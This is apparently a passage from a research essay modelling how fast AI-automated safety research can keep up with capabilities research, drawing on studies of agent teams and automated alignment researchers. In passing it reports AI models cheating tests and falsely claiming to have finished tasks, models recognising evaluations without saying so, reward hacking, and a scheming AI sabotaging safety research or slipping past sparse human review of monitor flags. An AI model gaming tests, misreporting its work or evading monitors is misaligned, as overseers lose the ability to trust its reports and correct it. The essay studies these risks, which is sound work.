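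In the very long run, the gap may close again, because software cannot improve for ever. Forethought assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software nears its limits. It guesses that these limits are 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI systems able to automate AI research. Near the limits, the larger group has almost nothing left to find, so the smaller one catches up. Whether safety research has such a limit is unknown.

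### More researchers, faster researchers and better ones

The research equation treats labour as a single quantity, so it does not distinguish many ordinary researchers from a few fast or brilliant ones. The effect of speed is easier to quantify than that of brilliance. In Forethought's model, 30 times as many copies speed up software progress by a factor of 2.8, while copies that think 30 times as fast speed it up by a factor of 5.5. The parallelization penalty doesn't apply to faster thinking, because a researcher doesn't duplicate its own work, but faster copies still have to share the same compute for experiments.

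A safety group with 10,000 copies would therefore progress about 1.6 times as fast, without using more chips, if it exchanged them for 1,000 copies that think ten times as fast. But the capabilities effort can make the same exchange, which would return the ratio between the two groups' rates of progress to what it was.

The effect of better researchers is harder to estimate. Tadepalli objects that the standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Chan and colleagues similarly doubt that even a huge number of mediocre researchers could replace one genius. Forethought's models assume that numbers can substitute for ability, since they convert a gain in ability into an equivalent number of copies. They treat doubling training efficiency as equivalent to having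 four times as many copies, which lies between estimates of about 3.2 from small machine learning experiments and about 5.7 from studies of human productivity.

In Tadepalli's own model, an explosion needs fast enough progress in both efficiency and capability. Capability here means the share of research tasks that AI can do. Tadepalli estimates it using measurements by the AI evaluation organisation METR of the longest tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate, where a task's length is the time it takes skilled humans. On the central estimate, doubling cumulative research shrinks the share of research work that only humans can do by a factor of about 2.5.

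Because the tasks depend on one another, this raises the maximum that research could achieve with unlimited AI labour by a factor of about 11. The corresponding r is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. This is much higher than the r of 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle to an explosion. Efficiency has the lower r in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, and both r values exceed 1 in 49% of the simulations.

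Even in this model, quantity can replace quality within a single task. If an AI system can do a task at all, doubling the number of adequate attempts counts the same as doubling the quality of the work. This assumption is more plausible for debugging a program than for choosing a research direction.

Critics usually cite the difference between having more researchers and having better ones as a reason to expect faster AI progress than the estimates of r imply. The same argument is mostly encouraging for a small safety group. If ten mediocre researchers can't replace a good one, then the group's disadvantage in number of copies matters less than the quality of the model it runs, and a group that has the lab's best model benefits from every improvement.

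But the same argument implies slower progress for a group that has to use an older model. If its model has had half the effective training compute of the newest one, and Forethought's exchange rate holds, each copy is worth a quarter of a copy of the newest model. A labour ratio of 0.1 then becomes 0.025. With equal experiment compute, the group's rate of progress falls from 50% to 33% of the larger group's. If more copies cannot make up for lower ability, the loss is larger, and the group may never solve some problems.

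All the measurements also come from research communities much smaller than the ones they are meant to describe. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could run the equivalent of about 20 million top researchers, if systems at that level cost as much to run as today's. The figure could be ten times too high or too low. A safety group with a tenth of that labour would have the equivalent of two million top researchers, several times the number of people working on AI software worldwide, which Forethought roughly puts in the hundreds of thousands.

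## Experiments that put more AI agents on one research problem

An experiment could separate λ from β, which historical growth records can't do. AI agents are models that plan and carry out work by themselves. A lab can run the same project many times from the same starting point, first with one agent and then with teams of ten or a hundred. This would be hard with people, because they remember what they found the last time.

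### What a direct test would measure

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The experiment would show the team size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

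The experiment has to fix the period because a lab can add agent-hours either by running more agents or by running them for longer. One agent working for ten days and ten agents working for one day both use ten agent-days. The single agent may slow down as the easy improvements run out, which is the effect of β. A test in which larger teams also ran for longer would mix this effect with the parallelization penalty.

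Even over a fixed period, β still affects the teams' final scores, but it doesn't affect the ratio of their times to a fixed goal. If one agent needs a time T₁ to reach some result and n agents need Tₙ:

λ = ln(T₁ / Tₙ) / ln(n)

Suppose one agent takes 20 hours to cut the cost of training by a tenth, and four agents take 10 hours. Then λ is ln 2 / ln 4, or 0.5. The four agents used 40 agent-hours, compared with 20 for the single agent. To apply the formula, the experimenters have to record each team's progress throughout the run.

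Much of what such a test needs already exists. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) is based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. Its 19 tasks follow successive human records, which could serve as milestones. Its 6,840 agent runs averaged about ten hours each, but they compared models, hints and search methods, not team sizes.

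Noise can seriously distort estimates of λ. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes runs of several days on the speedrun with three AI models, each in two harnesses (the software through which a model uses tools and keeps track of its work). The choice of harness made little difference compared with the noise of the experiment. If chance makes the measured ratio of times 1.5 times its true value, comparing one agent with two overstates λ by nearly 0.6, while comparing one with a hundred overstates it by only 0.09. A lab would therefore estimate λ more accurately by testing a few very different team sizes than by testing many similar ones.

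Agents may also get worse during a long run. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, gains typically levelled off after about nine hours. Agents then spent much of their compute on retries, debugging and repeats of similar experiments, apparently because they lost track as their working context filled up. If a lone agent gets worse in this way before it reaches the goal, T₁ is too long and the test overstates λ.

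### Automated safety researchers

Two studies connected with Anthropic's fellowship programme put teams of agents to work on safety problems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This problem is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

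The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings and code. In five days they reached a score of 0.97, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents' best method also worked on new datasets, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). But one of their methods brought no significant improvement when tried on Claude Sonnet 4.

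All the teams in the main comparisons had nine agents, so the study doesn't measure λ. Nobody knows what one agent or ninety would have achieved in the same five days. In a test of different team sizes, the time each team took to reach 0.9 would be more informative than the final score, because ninety agents could hardly have improved on 0.97.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to each of ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's defences). An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one GPU, and receive a score based on several safety benchmarks. The rules excluded any method that significantly damaged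 the model's general abilities.

Teams had up to 48 hours each. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so a full run cost at most about $960, excluding GPUs. Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, with the lowest result for sycophancy and the highest for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success).

For comparison, 28 safety researchers submitted 30 ideas on seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea and earned $150 an hour. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Giving a team one of the human ideas as a starting point did not improve its results.

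This study doesn't measure λ either, because Chen and colleagues never changed the number of agents while keeping everything else the same. The main teams had five agents, some later teams had eight and two week-long runs had twelve, but the larger teams worked on different models or under different scoring rules.

The week-long runs show why a graph of progress against agent-hours can mislead. Twelve agents tried to reduce ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once in GLM-4-32B, a much larger open model. Their score was 11.2 after two hours, 17.1 after a day and 21.6 after a week. Between the second hour and the end of the first day, total agent-hours grew twelvefold but the score rose by only about half. It rose by about a quarter over the next six days. The parallelization penalty can't explain this slowdown, because the number of agents never changed.

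### Varying the number of agents

Studies of capabilities tasks come closer to testing λ, since several of them vary the size of the team. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents did better than one on three of four tasks. On AHC014, a programming contest problem, their mean best score was 21% higher, or about 10% per doubling of the team. On nanochat-autoresearch, the task most like the one Trammell proposes, agents try to improve the training of a small language model, and four did no better than one.

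The speedup depends on how long a single agent would have needed to get the same score, so a 21% higher score doesn't mean research was 21% faster. λ is 1 if the single agent would have needed four times as long, and 0.13 if it would have needed only a fifth longer. The parallel agents improved by just 1.2% in the second half of their budget, so one agent might take a very long time to gain an extra 21%, or might never reach it.

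*AutoScientists* (2026) reports that larger teams were not consistently better. On one task, the two smallest teams did better than the standard team of nine, and the largest team was not the best on any task. The paper recommends using only as many agents as are needed to keep the available experiment compute in use.

The same paper describes a test that kept the team the same but raised the number of GPUs from one to four. The team finished its experiments 2.18 times as fast, a gain of 48% per doubling of GPUs. The formula for λ then gives an exponent of 0.56 for experiment compute. This exponent measures only how fast the team ran experiments, not how much it learned from them.

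In *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), eight agents with a GPU each ran about eight times as many experiments as one agent, so running more experiments need not involve a parallelization penalty. Any penalty would come from agents duplicating experiments or running them too early. On 30 machine-learning competitions, the system reached an average percentile rank of 81.5% after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72 hours. It had eight agents in both cases, so the small gain reflects the longer running time rather than more agents.

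*ENPIRE* (2026) uses the right measure, which is the time taken to reach a fixed goal. Each agent had its own robot and looked for a better way to train it, copying and merging other agents' successful recipes. Adding agents and robots greatly shortened the time the group needed to find a reliable recipe. Because agents and robots were added together, the result doesn't separate the effect of labour from that of equipment.

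Extra agents can also work as critics. *AI-Supervisor* (2026) compares teams of one, three, five and seven agents that looked for gaps in existing research on ten tasks. The system kept only findings that enough agents agreed on, so larger teams set a stricter standard and produced fewer findings, 3.9 per task with seven agents compared with 6.2 with one. The best finding scored 4.1 with one agent and 4.0 with seven, while the average finding scored highest with three agents. The similar best scores do not show that λ is zero, because the additional agents mainly filtered ideas and the experiment could not measure whether they could have found new ones faster.

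### One exponent from published numbers

One published comparison gives enough detail for a rough value of λ. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a language model to work as an organisation in which a chief agent can hire up to eight specialists. On average over 12 benchmarks, these organisations scored about as well as a single agent that generated the same total amount of text, but took about a third of the time. If the organisation counts as nine agents:

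λ = ln 3 / ln 9 = 0.5

Each doubling of the team then speeds up the work by 41%, and a group with a tenth of the labour works at 32% of the larger group's rate. If organisations hired only four specialists on average, making five agents in all, λ would be 0.68 and the smaller group would work at 21% of the larger group's rate.

The result also depends on whether agents count as labour while they wait for one another. The organisation and the single agent generated the same amount of text, but the organisation finished in a third of the time. If all agents write at the same speed, only about three of its agents were writing at any moment. Counting just those three gives λ = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, and the small group has no advantage. A lab may well prefer this way of counting, since waiting agents use little computing power.

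The comparison probably makes the organisations look better than they are. The single agent had to think for longer than it normally would to use as much text as a whole organisation, and long runs can be unproductive.

Coordination also affects the exponent. Zarov and colleagues had eight agents attempt each task independently and then selected one of the results. This scored about as well as the organisation but took nearly twice as long, so it was only about 1.6 times as fast as a single agent. This gives an exponent of a little over 0.2 for eight agents, compared with 0.5 for the organisation. A group with a tenth of a larger group's labour would work at about 60% of the larger group's rate if no agents coordinated, but at 32% if all of them coordinated as well as the organisation did. Better coordination makes both groups faster but helps the larger one more.

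On one 12-hour benchmark, organisations of agents were slower than a single agent at first because they spent time hiring and planning. Those with two or four hired specialists moved ahead after about 24 minutes. A 15-minute test would therefore have made extra agents look harmful.

These exponents come from one model on short tasks with clear scores, mostly unlike research. They also rely on running times that were calculated rather than measured. The organisations did not improve results on coding benchmarks. Two other models, which had not been trained for this kind of teamwork, each did worse as organisations than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. A λ of 0.5 for nine agents may also not hold for thousands, especially if a team reaches the parallelization ceiling.

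Zarov and colleagues cite a much larger team, the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. The safety group is the same size in the example with 100,000 capabilities researchers. But calculating an exponent from this work would require a comparable attempt by 1,000 agents.

### How copies duplicate and coordinate

Copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas first because they have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds.

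Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' ideas into 11 families. Nine agents without different starting points quickly settled on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. Anthropic reports that these agents scored almost three times the human baseline, which puts them a little below 0.69. Nine agents with different starting points reached 0.97 with no extra labour, although the starting points were deliberately vague suggestions, such as using interpretability tools.

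Duplication wastes labour in both large and small groups, so it doesn't automatically favour small ones. The table compares teams of 9 and 90 agents on a hypothetical problem with 11 possible approaches, where progress is the number of approaches that a team tries at least once. The probabilities are invented.

| How each agent chooses an approach | Tried by 9 agents | Tried by 90 agents | Small team's progress relative to the large team's |
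|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one that is still free, if any | 9 | 11 | 82% |
| Picks at random | 6.3 | 11 | 58% |
| Picks the same favourite 80% of the time, otherwise at random from the rest | 2.7 | 9.4 | 28% |

When agents strongly favour the same approach, they rarely come up with unusual ideas, so a team needs many agents to find them. The small team therefore has the most to gain from assigning directions to its agents. The teams would be equal again only if every agent always chose the favourite, since each team would then try just one approach.

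Chen and colleagues found less benefit from deliberate diversity. They ran 21 teams on the jailbreak problem. Seven teams started without a human idea, seven started from one shared idea, and in the other seven, each of the five agents started from a different idea. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, though the difference was within the margin of error.

Teams with different ideas used more varied methods than teams with one shared idea, but only at first. Chen and colleagues measured diversity by entropy, which is 3 bits if a team uses all eight families of methods equally and 0 if it uses only one. Teams with five different ideas began at 1.9 bits, equivalent to using 3.7 families equally, compared with 1.5 bits for teams with one shared idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 attempts, and diversity in all the teams later fell to around 0.4 bits, equivalent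 to 1.3 families.

Agents that converge on one family of methods may still be doing distinct work, since they can test different versions of a good method. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, yet scores kept improving. Agents working on two other faults switched to another type of training when it proved better. Across the ten faults, teams typically reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run, when their methods were somewhat more varied than later. This could mean that variety helps, or just that early improvements are easier.

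In a smaller test on sycophancy and power seeking, an AI judge rejected proposals it considered too predictable. The winning methods were more original, and their benchmark scores were at least as good as before. In separate simulated conversations, however, the new method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

Copies can easily share code and logs, which may partly make up for their similarity, but how they share matters. In preliminary runs, Wen and colleagues got the best results by copying all findings into every agent's own workspace, where agents came across results they would not have thought to search for. Having agents search a shared database by keyword worked less well.

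Chen and colleagues also removed the shared forum from a team of five working on sycophancy. In its first 150 scored attempts, the team closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score with the forum and 17.1% without it. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs under the same conditions differed by more than these two did. The result is consistent with the idea that sharing helps, but is far from proving it.

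Sharing can also make agents too similar. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compares three ways of organising agents that write faster GPU programs: working independently, sharing results, and sharing results with a specialised role for each agent. The agents that shared results and had roles wrote the fastest programs in all seven comparisons. Their programs took 1.9% to 27.5% less time to run than those from independent agents, and 1.3% to 33.9% less time than those from agents that shared without roles. Sharing without roles must have done worse than working independently in at least one comparison, because 33.9% is more than the largest advantage over independent agents.

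## Whether safety research has the same returns as capabilities research

The ratio s^λ describes a race between safety and capabilities only if both fields obey the same equation, with the same θ, λ and β. If each field has its own constants, and both are at level 1, the ratio of safety's rate of progress to that of capabilities becomes:

(θ_S / θ_C) · (q · s)^(λ_S) · R^(λ_S − λ_C)

The subscripts S and C stand for safety and capabilities. The new factor q is a discount on labour that measures how much useful work an AI copy does in safety research compared with capabilities research. At q = 1, copies are equally useful in both fields.

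Most of this doesn't affect the comparison with an imaginary safety group ten times the size, because both safety groups have the same constants. But a safety group can do well in that comparison and still fall behind capabilities research. For example, if λ is 0.3 in safety and 0.5 in capabilities, a 100-fold increase in everyone's AI labour makes capabilities research ten times as fast but safety research only about four times as fast. So a low λ helps a small safety group keep up with a larger one, but it also means that safety research gains little from the lab's growing AI workforce.

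Nobody has measured λ for safety research as a whole. It might be high, because safety covers many loosely related problems and newcomers can spread out among them, or low, if progress depends on rare insights that even a thousand extra agents would not have.

### Why a small group might be enough

Safety is a younger and smaller field than capabilities, so it may have more easy discoveries left. Suppose people have so far put 1,000 researcher-years into safety and 100,000 into capabilities (invented numbers). In one year, 10,000 copies would multiply the total amount of safety research by 11, while 100,000 copies would only double the total for capabilities. With the same β in both fields and no parallelization penalty, safety would double its level about 3.5 times as often as capabilities in that year. In the second year it would do so only about 1.6 times as often, because safety would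 no longer be as neglected.

A field may also be small because its problems are hard to make progress on. And a young field is harder to automate, as Carlsmith points out in an essay on automating alignment research. There are few examples of good alignment work to train AI systems on and few experts to give them feedback, so q may be low in the field where discoveries are easiest.

Some solutions to alignment might keep working at every later level of capability, whereas capabilities research looks like an endless search for better algorithms. Because a lasting solution would be a fixed goal, a small group whose labour keeps growing exponentially would reach it after a limited delay, and would then no longer have to keep pace with capabilities research. The danger could still arrive before the solution, and a new kind of AI system could make the solution obsolete.

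A lab can use safety results from outside too. In one classification of safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025, frontier labs contributed to 36% of those with known affiliations and to 52% of the highly cited ones. A language model classified only 2.7% of the contributions as needing a frontier model for their central result. That figure probably understates how much access to frontier models matters, since researchers who lack it choose questions they can answer without it.

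In the equation, outside research adds to the group's labour. If outsiders contribute as much usable work as the 10,000 copies, the group's rate at λ = 0.5 rises from 0.32 to 0.45 times the capabilities effort's rate. But if the lab's AI labour then grows 100-fold and the outsiders' labour doesn't, the group's rate falls back to 0.32 times, so the benefit lasts only if outsiders get AI labour as well.

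### What AI labour is worth without clear scores

In capabilities research, an agent can change a training method, run a benchmark and see whether the score rises. Chan and colleagues cite these clear measures of success as one reason to expect companies to automate AI research before most other work. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (2026), Lermen argues that automation will therefore favour capabilities over alignment. People want an aligned system to accept correction and not to deceive them or seek power, but these properties are hard to define, let alone score. Some areas of alignment research do have benchmarks, including parts of interpretability.

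Where scores exist, a model may do well because it recognises the test. Lermen cites Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview. In about 29% of transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested it was aware of being evaluated, but it mentioned this in only about 1%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Agents that optimised such a score could raise it without making anything safer.

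If AI labour is a fifth as productive in safety research for these reasons, a tenth of the labour has the effect of a fiftieth. At λ = 0.5, the safety group then works at 0.14 of the capabilities effort's rate instead of 0.32. To make up the difference, it would need five times as much labour, or half as much as the whole capabilities effort has.

A low λ reduces the loss. At λ = 0.3, the rate falls only from 0.50 to 0.31, because the missing labour would have added little. This holds if "a fifth as productive" means that the group has to discard the work from four of every five agent-hours. If the group instead makes as many discoveries as before but each is worth a fifth as much, θ falls, and a low λ does not reduce the loss. In that case, the rate at λ = 0.5 would be 0.06.

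The discount probably varies a good deal within safety research. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it:

- In "number go up" work, a single quantitative measure settles whether something is an improvement.
- In normal science, people judge a claim by experiments and by whether its predictions come true.
- In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, they can only think about the claim and argue.

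Carlsmith classes much alignment research as normal science, and calls this part empirical alignment research. Conceptual alignment research includes working out threats that nobody can test yet, clarifying what "agency" means and planning an overall strategy. He is fairly optimistic about automating the empirical work, since people have a good record of judging normal science, but is much less sure about automating the conceptual work.

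He also doubts that capabilities research is as easy to check as people assume. Capabilities researchers have to choose and interpret experiments, and AI models already cheat on the kind of coding tasks that this research depends on. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to solve some of the checking problems that hold back safety research, though the solutions may come too late in an intelligence explosion.

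Alignment research that mixes empirical and conceptual work can be slow even if agents are excellent at one of them. If agents make empirical work ten times as fast and conceptual work 1.5 times as fast, a project that used to split its time equally between them becomes only 2.6 times as fast, while one that was 90% empirical becomes 6.4 times as fast. Anthropic's automated researchers worked on faults that could be scored, and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) acknowledges that the results may not generalise to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

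How useful agents are can also change within one project. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* originally estimated that 6 to 12 months of better tools, without better models, could make an interpretability project three to five times as fast as it had been a year earlier. Agents would run batches of short experiments on toy models and pass the promising results to people. Two months later, the project had moved to real models. Runs that had taken less than an hour now took more than three, the measures of success had become less clear, and the estimate had fallen to 1.5 to 2 times.

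With λ at 0.5, a drop from the middle of the higher range to the middle of the lower one is equivalent to losing about four fifths of the labour. Part of the drop came from slower experiments, which extra labour would not fix. These figures are one person's guesses about one project, but a similar drop is to be expected when safety work moves from toy models to the systems people are worried about.

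A broader forecast ranked areas of research by how soon AI would make them ten times as fast. The forecaster rated five areas of safety and five of capabilities on seven factors, such as quality of feedback and need for new insights, and averaged these ratings with those of several chatbots. On a scale from 1 to 10, safety scored 5.2 on average and capabilities 6.45, and the forecaster expected most capabilities areas to reach the tenfold speed-up first. Alignment theory came last, but improvements to pre-training scored below AI control (ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned), because pre-training research needs so much compute.

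Feedback quality, rated 3.4 for safety and 7.5 for capabilities, contributed most to the gap. Safety research needs less compute, which offset most of this difference. A model with a separate term for experiment compute should exclude the compute rating to avoid counting that advantage twice, which leaves averages of about 4.0 for safety and 7.3 for capabilities. The ratings can't be converted into a value of q. They also leave out how easily agents can divide the work and how much harder the problems get, so they can't be used to estimate λ or β.

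### When the two fields may drift apart

The discount on safety labour could change over time. While people still do the work of automating research, they improve the tools for both fields at human speed, and neither field can get far ahead by accident. Strongly superintelligent AI could presumably do any kind of research, so progress would depend on how a lab divided its compute and how steeply returns diminished in each field. A large gap between the fields is most likely in the period between these two stages, when AI systems surpass people in some kinds of research but not in others.

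Capabilities research is more likely than safety research to get ahead in this middle period, though the reverse is possible in principle. Capabilities research has simpler measures of progress, and recognising a safe direction may take philosophical judgement that capabilities work doesn't need. Simple measures should matter less later, if AI systems come to understand a field well enough for their own judgement to serve as the measure.

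The middle period may also be when safety matters most. Systems about as capable as people have limited ways to cause an existential catastrophe, and by the time strong superintelligence arrives, earlier systems may have worked out much of the theory of how to align it. This is speculative, but if it is right, even a temporary discount could do most of its damage when safety research is most needed.

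For example, suppose the labour ratio stays at 0.1, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, while capabilities rise from level 1 to level 10. Without a discount, safety rises from 1 to 3.8. If safety labour is worth a fifth as much while capabilities rise from 2 to 6, safety is at 1.9 instead of 2.6 when capabilities reach 6, and at 3.1 instead of 3.8 when they reach 10. A lab could prevent this loss by giving the safety group five times as much labour while the discount lasts.

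Safety research may also become harder because capabilities advance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, predicts that alignment research will become harder to supervise as agents become more capable, because their work will be more complicated and there will be more ways they could be misaligned. This resembles a high β, but β only describes how research gets harder as its own field advances. Here, progress in capabilities makes safety research harder even if safety research itself has not advanced.

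Suppose the rate of safety progress is inversely proportional to the square root of the level of capabilities, again with λ = 0.5 and β = 1. When capabilities have improved a hundredfold, a safety group with a tenth of the labour has improved safety 6.7-fold, compared with 32-fold without this effect. Even a safety group as large as the capabilities effort would improve safety only 19-fold. Steep diminishing returns can make a small group nearly as good as a large one here, but both fall far behind capabilities.

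### Research that misleads

Bad research can do harm as well as waste labour, and a discount on labour accounts only for the waste. Bowkis and colleagues consider a lab that uses each generation of AI agents to help decide whether the next is safe. The agents' research goes into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the assessment contains unnoticed errors, the lab may believe a dangerous system is safe and deploy it. Later work exposes such mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment they may be discovered only when they lead to a catastrophe.

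Misleading research raises the level of safety the lab believes it has without raising the actual level, so the research equation needs a separate version of S for each.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this can happen even if no agent attempts sabotage. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that people don't expect, such as giving a test of scheming a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. Current models already misreport their work on hard tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

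Even correct results can mislead when people combine them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all find evidence against scheming but all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose the lab initially thinks scheming is 50% likely, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. Ten independent papers would lower the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. If the shared assumption means the ten papers provide only as much evidence as one, the probability is still 33%.

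A group with a tenth of the labour might have written just one of those papers. It would have as much real evidence as the larger group, and a more accurate idea of the risk. This is an extreme case, and a larger group could use its extra labour to test the assumption or to try methods that don't depend on it. But copies that all share the assumption may never question it.

AI agents produce far more text than people can check. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents produce about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, while 1,000 people reading full-time get through about 100 million words. The ten people in *Ten people on the inside* could read about one word in a million. Pistillo and colleagues report that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and that people review about 50 of them.

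In capabilities research, people can often check a result by running a benchmark, without reading all the work behind it. Where safety results need human judgement, the time people have for checking limits how much labour is useful. If a safety group has 10,000 copies but its staff can check the work of only 2,500, the other 7,500 add results that nobody has confirmed. Counting only confirmed results, the group's rate of progress at λ = 0.5 drops from 0.32 to 0.16 of the capabilities effort's.

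Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because his target is modest. He wants AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and people can judge work at that level more easily than superhuman work. He suspects that building such systems takes a lot of empirical research but no major conceptual advances. The systems could then help with the conceptual work needed for superintelligence. Bowkis and colleagues think labs face judgements nobody can reliably check much earlier, as soon as they have to decide what their experiments imply about a more capable system. Carlsmith accepts that combining the evidence into a risk assessment is partly conceptual, so they disagree mainly about how much of this work people can still do themselves.

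If Carlsmith is right, safety research has a feedback loop that the standard model omits. Empirical research can test methods of checking AI work, for example by having non-experts use them on problems whose answers experts know. Better checking makes AI labour more useful for safety, and at λ = 0.5 raising q from a fifth to 1 would more than double the group's rate of progress. A scheming AI could also reverse this loop by withholding its best ideas or sabotaging the research, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that agents with authority over research could approve safety experiments that waste resources.

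### Minimum useful scale

In the research equation, any amount of labour produces some progress. A real safety group might be too small to achieve anything useful.

Having several problems to solve isn't enough to cause this. With five problems, a small group and a large one both divide their labour by five, so the ratio of their rates stays at s^λ. The ratio does change if each problem also needs a fixed amount of labour for upkeep. Suppose each problem needs 2,000 copies to maintain test environments and track results, and only additional copies make progress. A group of 10,000 that worked on all five problems at once would make no progress. At λ = 0.5, it does better to work on three problems and then the other two, but it still takes about six times as long as a group of 100,000, compared with 3.2 times without this overhead.

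An estimate of 2,000 copies for the fixed overhead is probably too high, and a group with thousands of copies is more likely to run short of staff or computing power. Ten employees may not be able to direct five research programmes, however many agents each programme has. A group that never controls a whole computing cluster also can't run an experiment that needs one for a month.

Partial solutions can also be worth less than their share of the work. Suppose an AI system has five separate faults, each with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 67%. A large group would fix all five in time. At λ = 0.5, a group with a tenth of the labour gets through about a third of the work, enough to fix one or two faults. Fixing two lowers the risk to 49%. But if the danger is a scheming AI that looks for any remaining weakness, fixing two may hardly lower the risk.

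An overall safety assessment has a similar minimum, because a lab can't rely on it until it covers every important way the system could be unsafe. Bowkis and colleagues describe a range from one experiment that settles whether the system is safe to a large body of evidence that people have to weigh as a whole. A small group is much more likely to succeed if one experiment is enough.

### Whether a constant 5% is enough

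One argument holds that it could be enough for a company to spend 5% of its resources on alignment now and keep spending 5% once its AI systems match human researchers, because the alignment workforce would become more capable just as alignment becomes harder and more urgent. The counterargument is that 5% might be enough but probably won't be. Lasting solutions to alignment may well exist, but capabilities are likely to reach superintelligence before anyone finds them.

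The standard model supports part of the argument, because in that model the speed of capabilities progress doesn't matter as long as both groups share every improvement in AI labour. If safety gets 5% of the labour and capabilities gets the other 95%, the ratio of safety to capabilities labour is about 0.053. The table gives the safety group's rate of progress relative to the capabilities group's when both fields are at the same level and have the same θ and λ.

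| λ | Labour ratio 0.1 | Labour ratio 0.1, labour a fifth as productive | 5% of resources | 5% of resources, labour a fifth as productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

At λ = 0.5, 5% of the lab's research labour is enough if safety needs to advance at most 23% as fast as capabilities. That limit falls to 10% if AI labour is a fifth as productive in safety research as in capabilities research. If safety needs to advance half as fast as capabilities, the safety group needs a quarter as much labour as the capabilities effort when AI labour is equally productive in both, and 1.25 times as much when it is a fifth as productive in safety.

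Speed alone is no objection, so a sceptic has to identify something that holds back safety in particular. This could be a low q, too few people to check the results, alignment problems that grow with capabilities, or a low θ because alignment is the harder problem. Each of these is plausible, but neither side estimates how fast safety needs to advance.

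## How much labour and compute safety groups get

In the main example, the safety group has a tenth as much AI labour as the capabilities effort. Guesses for labs that care little about safety range from 0.1% to 3%. Anthropic's figures for one week in July 2026 are close to a tenth.

### Guesses for a reluctant lab

The ten employees in *Ten people on the inside* have about 3% of their company's compute. According to the discussion under the post, such a company might employ 1,000 researchers, so ten people would get 1% if compute were divided by headcount. One participant had persuaded Shlegeris that the share would be higher, because colleagues who don't share the group's worries would still see the point of much of its work, such as monitoring how the company uses its own AI systems or fine-tuning a model to give forecasts and advice.

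A commenter whom others in the discussion call Rohin also started from 1% but lowered the estimate to about 0.3%, for two reasons. The ten are not the kind of capabilities team that needs a lot of compute, and their projects are presumably less useful to the company than its other research, or somebody else would already be doing them. Rohin considered 0.3% enough for useful safety work.

Much of the gap between 0.3% and 3% depends on who the ten people are. Rohin could imagine a well-chosen group getting 1%, and the reply was that at least some of the ten would indeed need unusual political skill. The group could also get nothing. Another commenter pointed out that automation might let a company do its most important work with a small trusted circle, which might not include the ten.

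Cotra gave 80,000 Hours an even lower guess of 100 out of 100,000, or 0.1%. Those 100 might still outnumber the lab's previous human safety staff, so the lab could truthfully report that its safety effort had grown.

She thought labs were more likely to fail because they redirected too little labour to safety than because alignment turned out to be too hard or misaligned AI systems refused to help. She worried about competition, and also that large companies are bad at changing direction suddenly. If the critical period lasts only months, a lab could spend much of it debating whether to move its AI labour. She would therefore like labs to raise safety's share of their internal AI use steadily, well before that period begins.

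### OpenAI's 20% pledge

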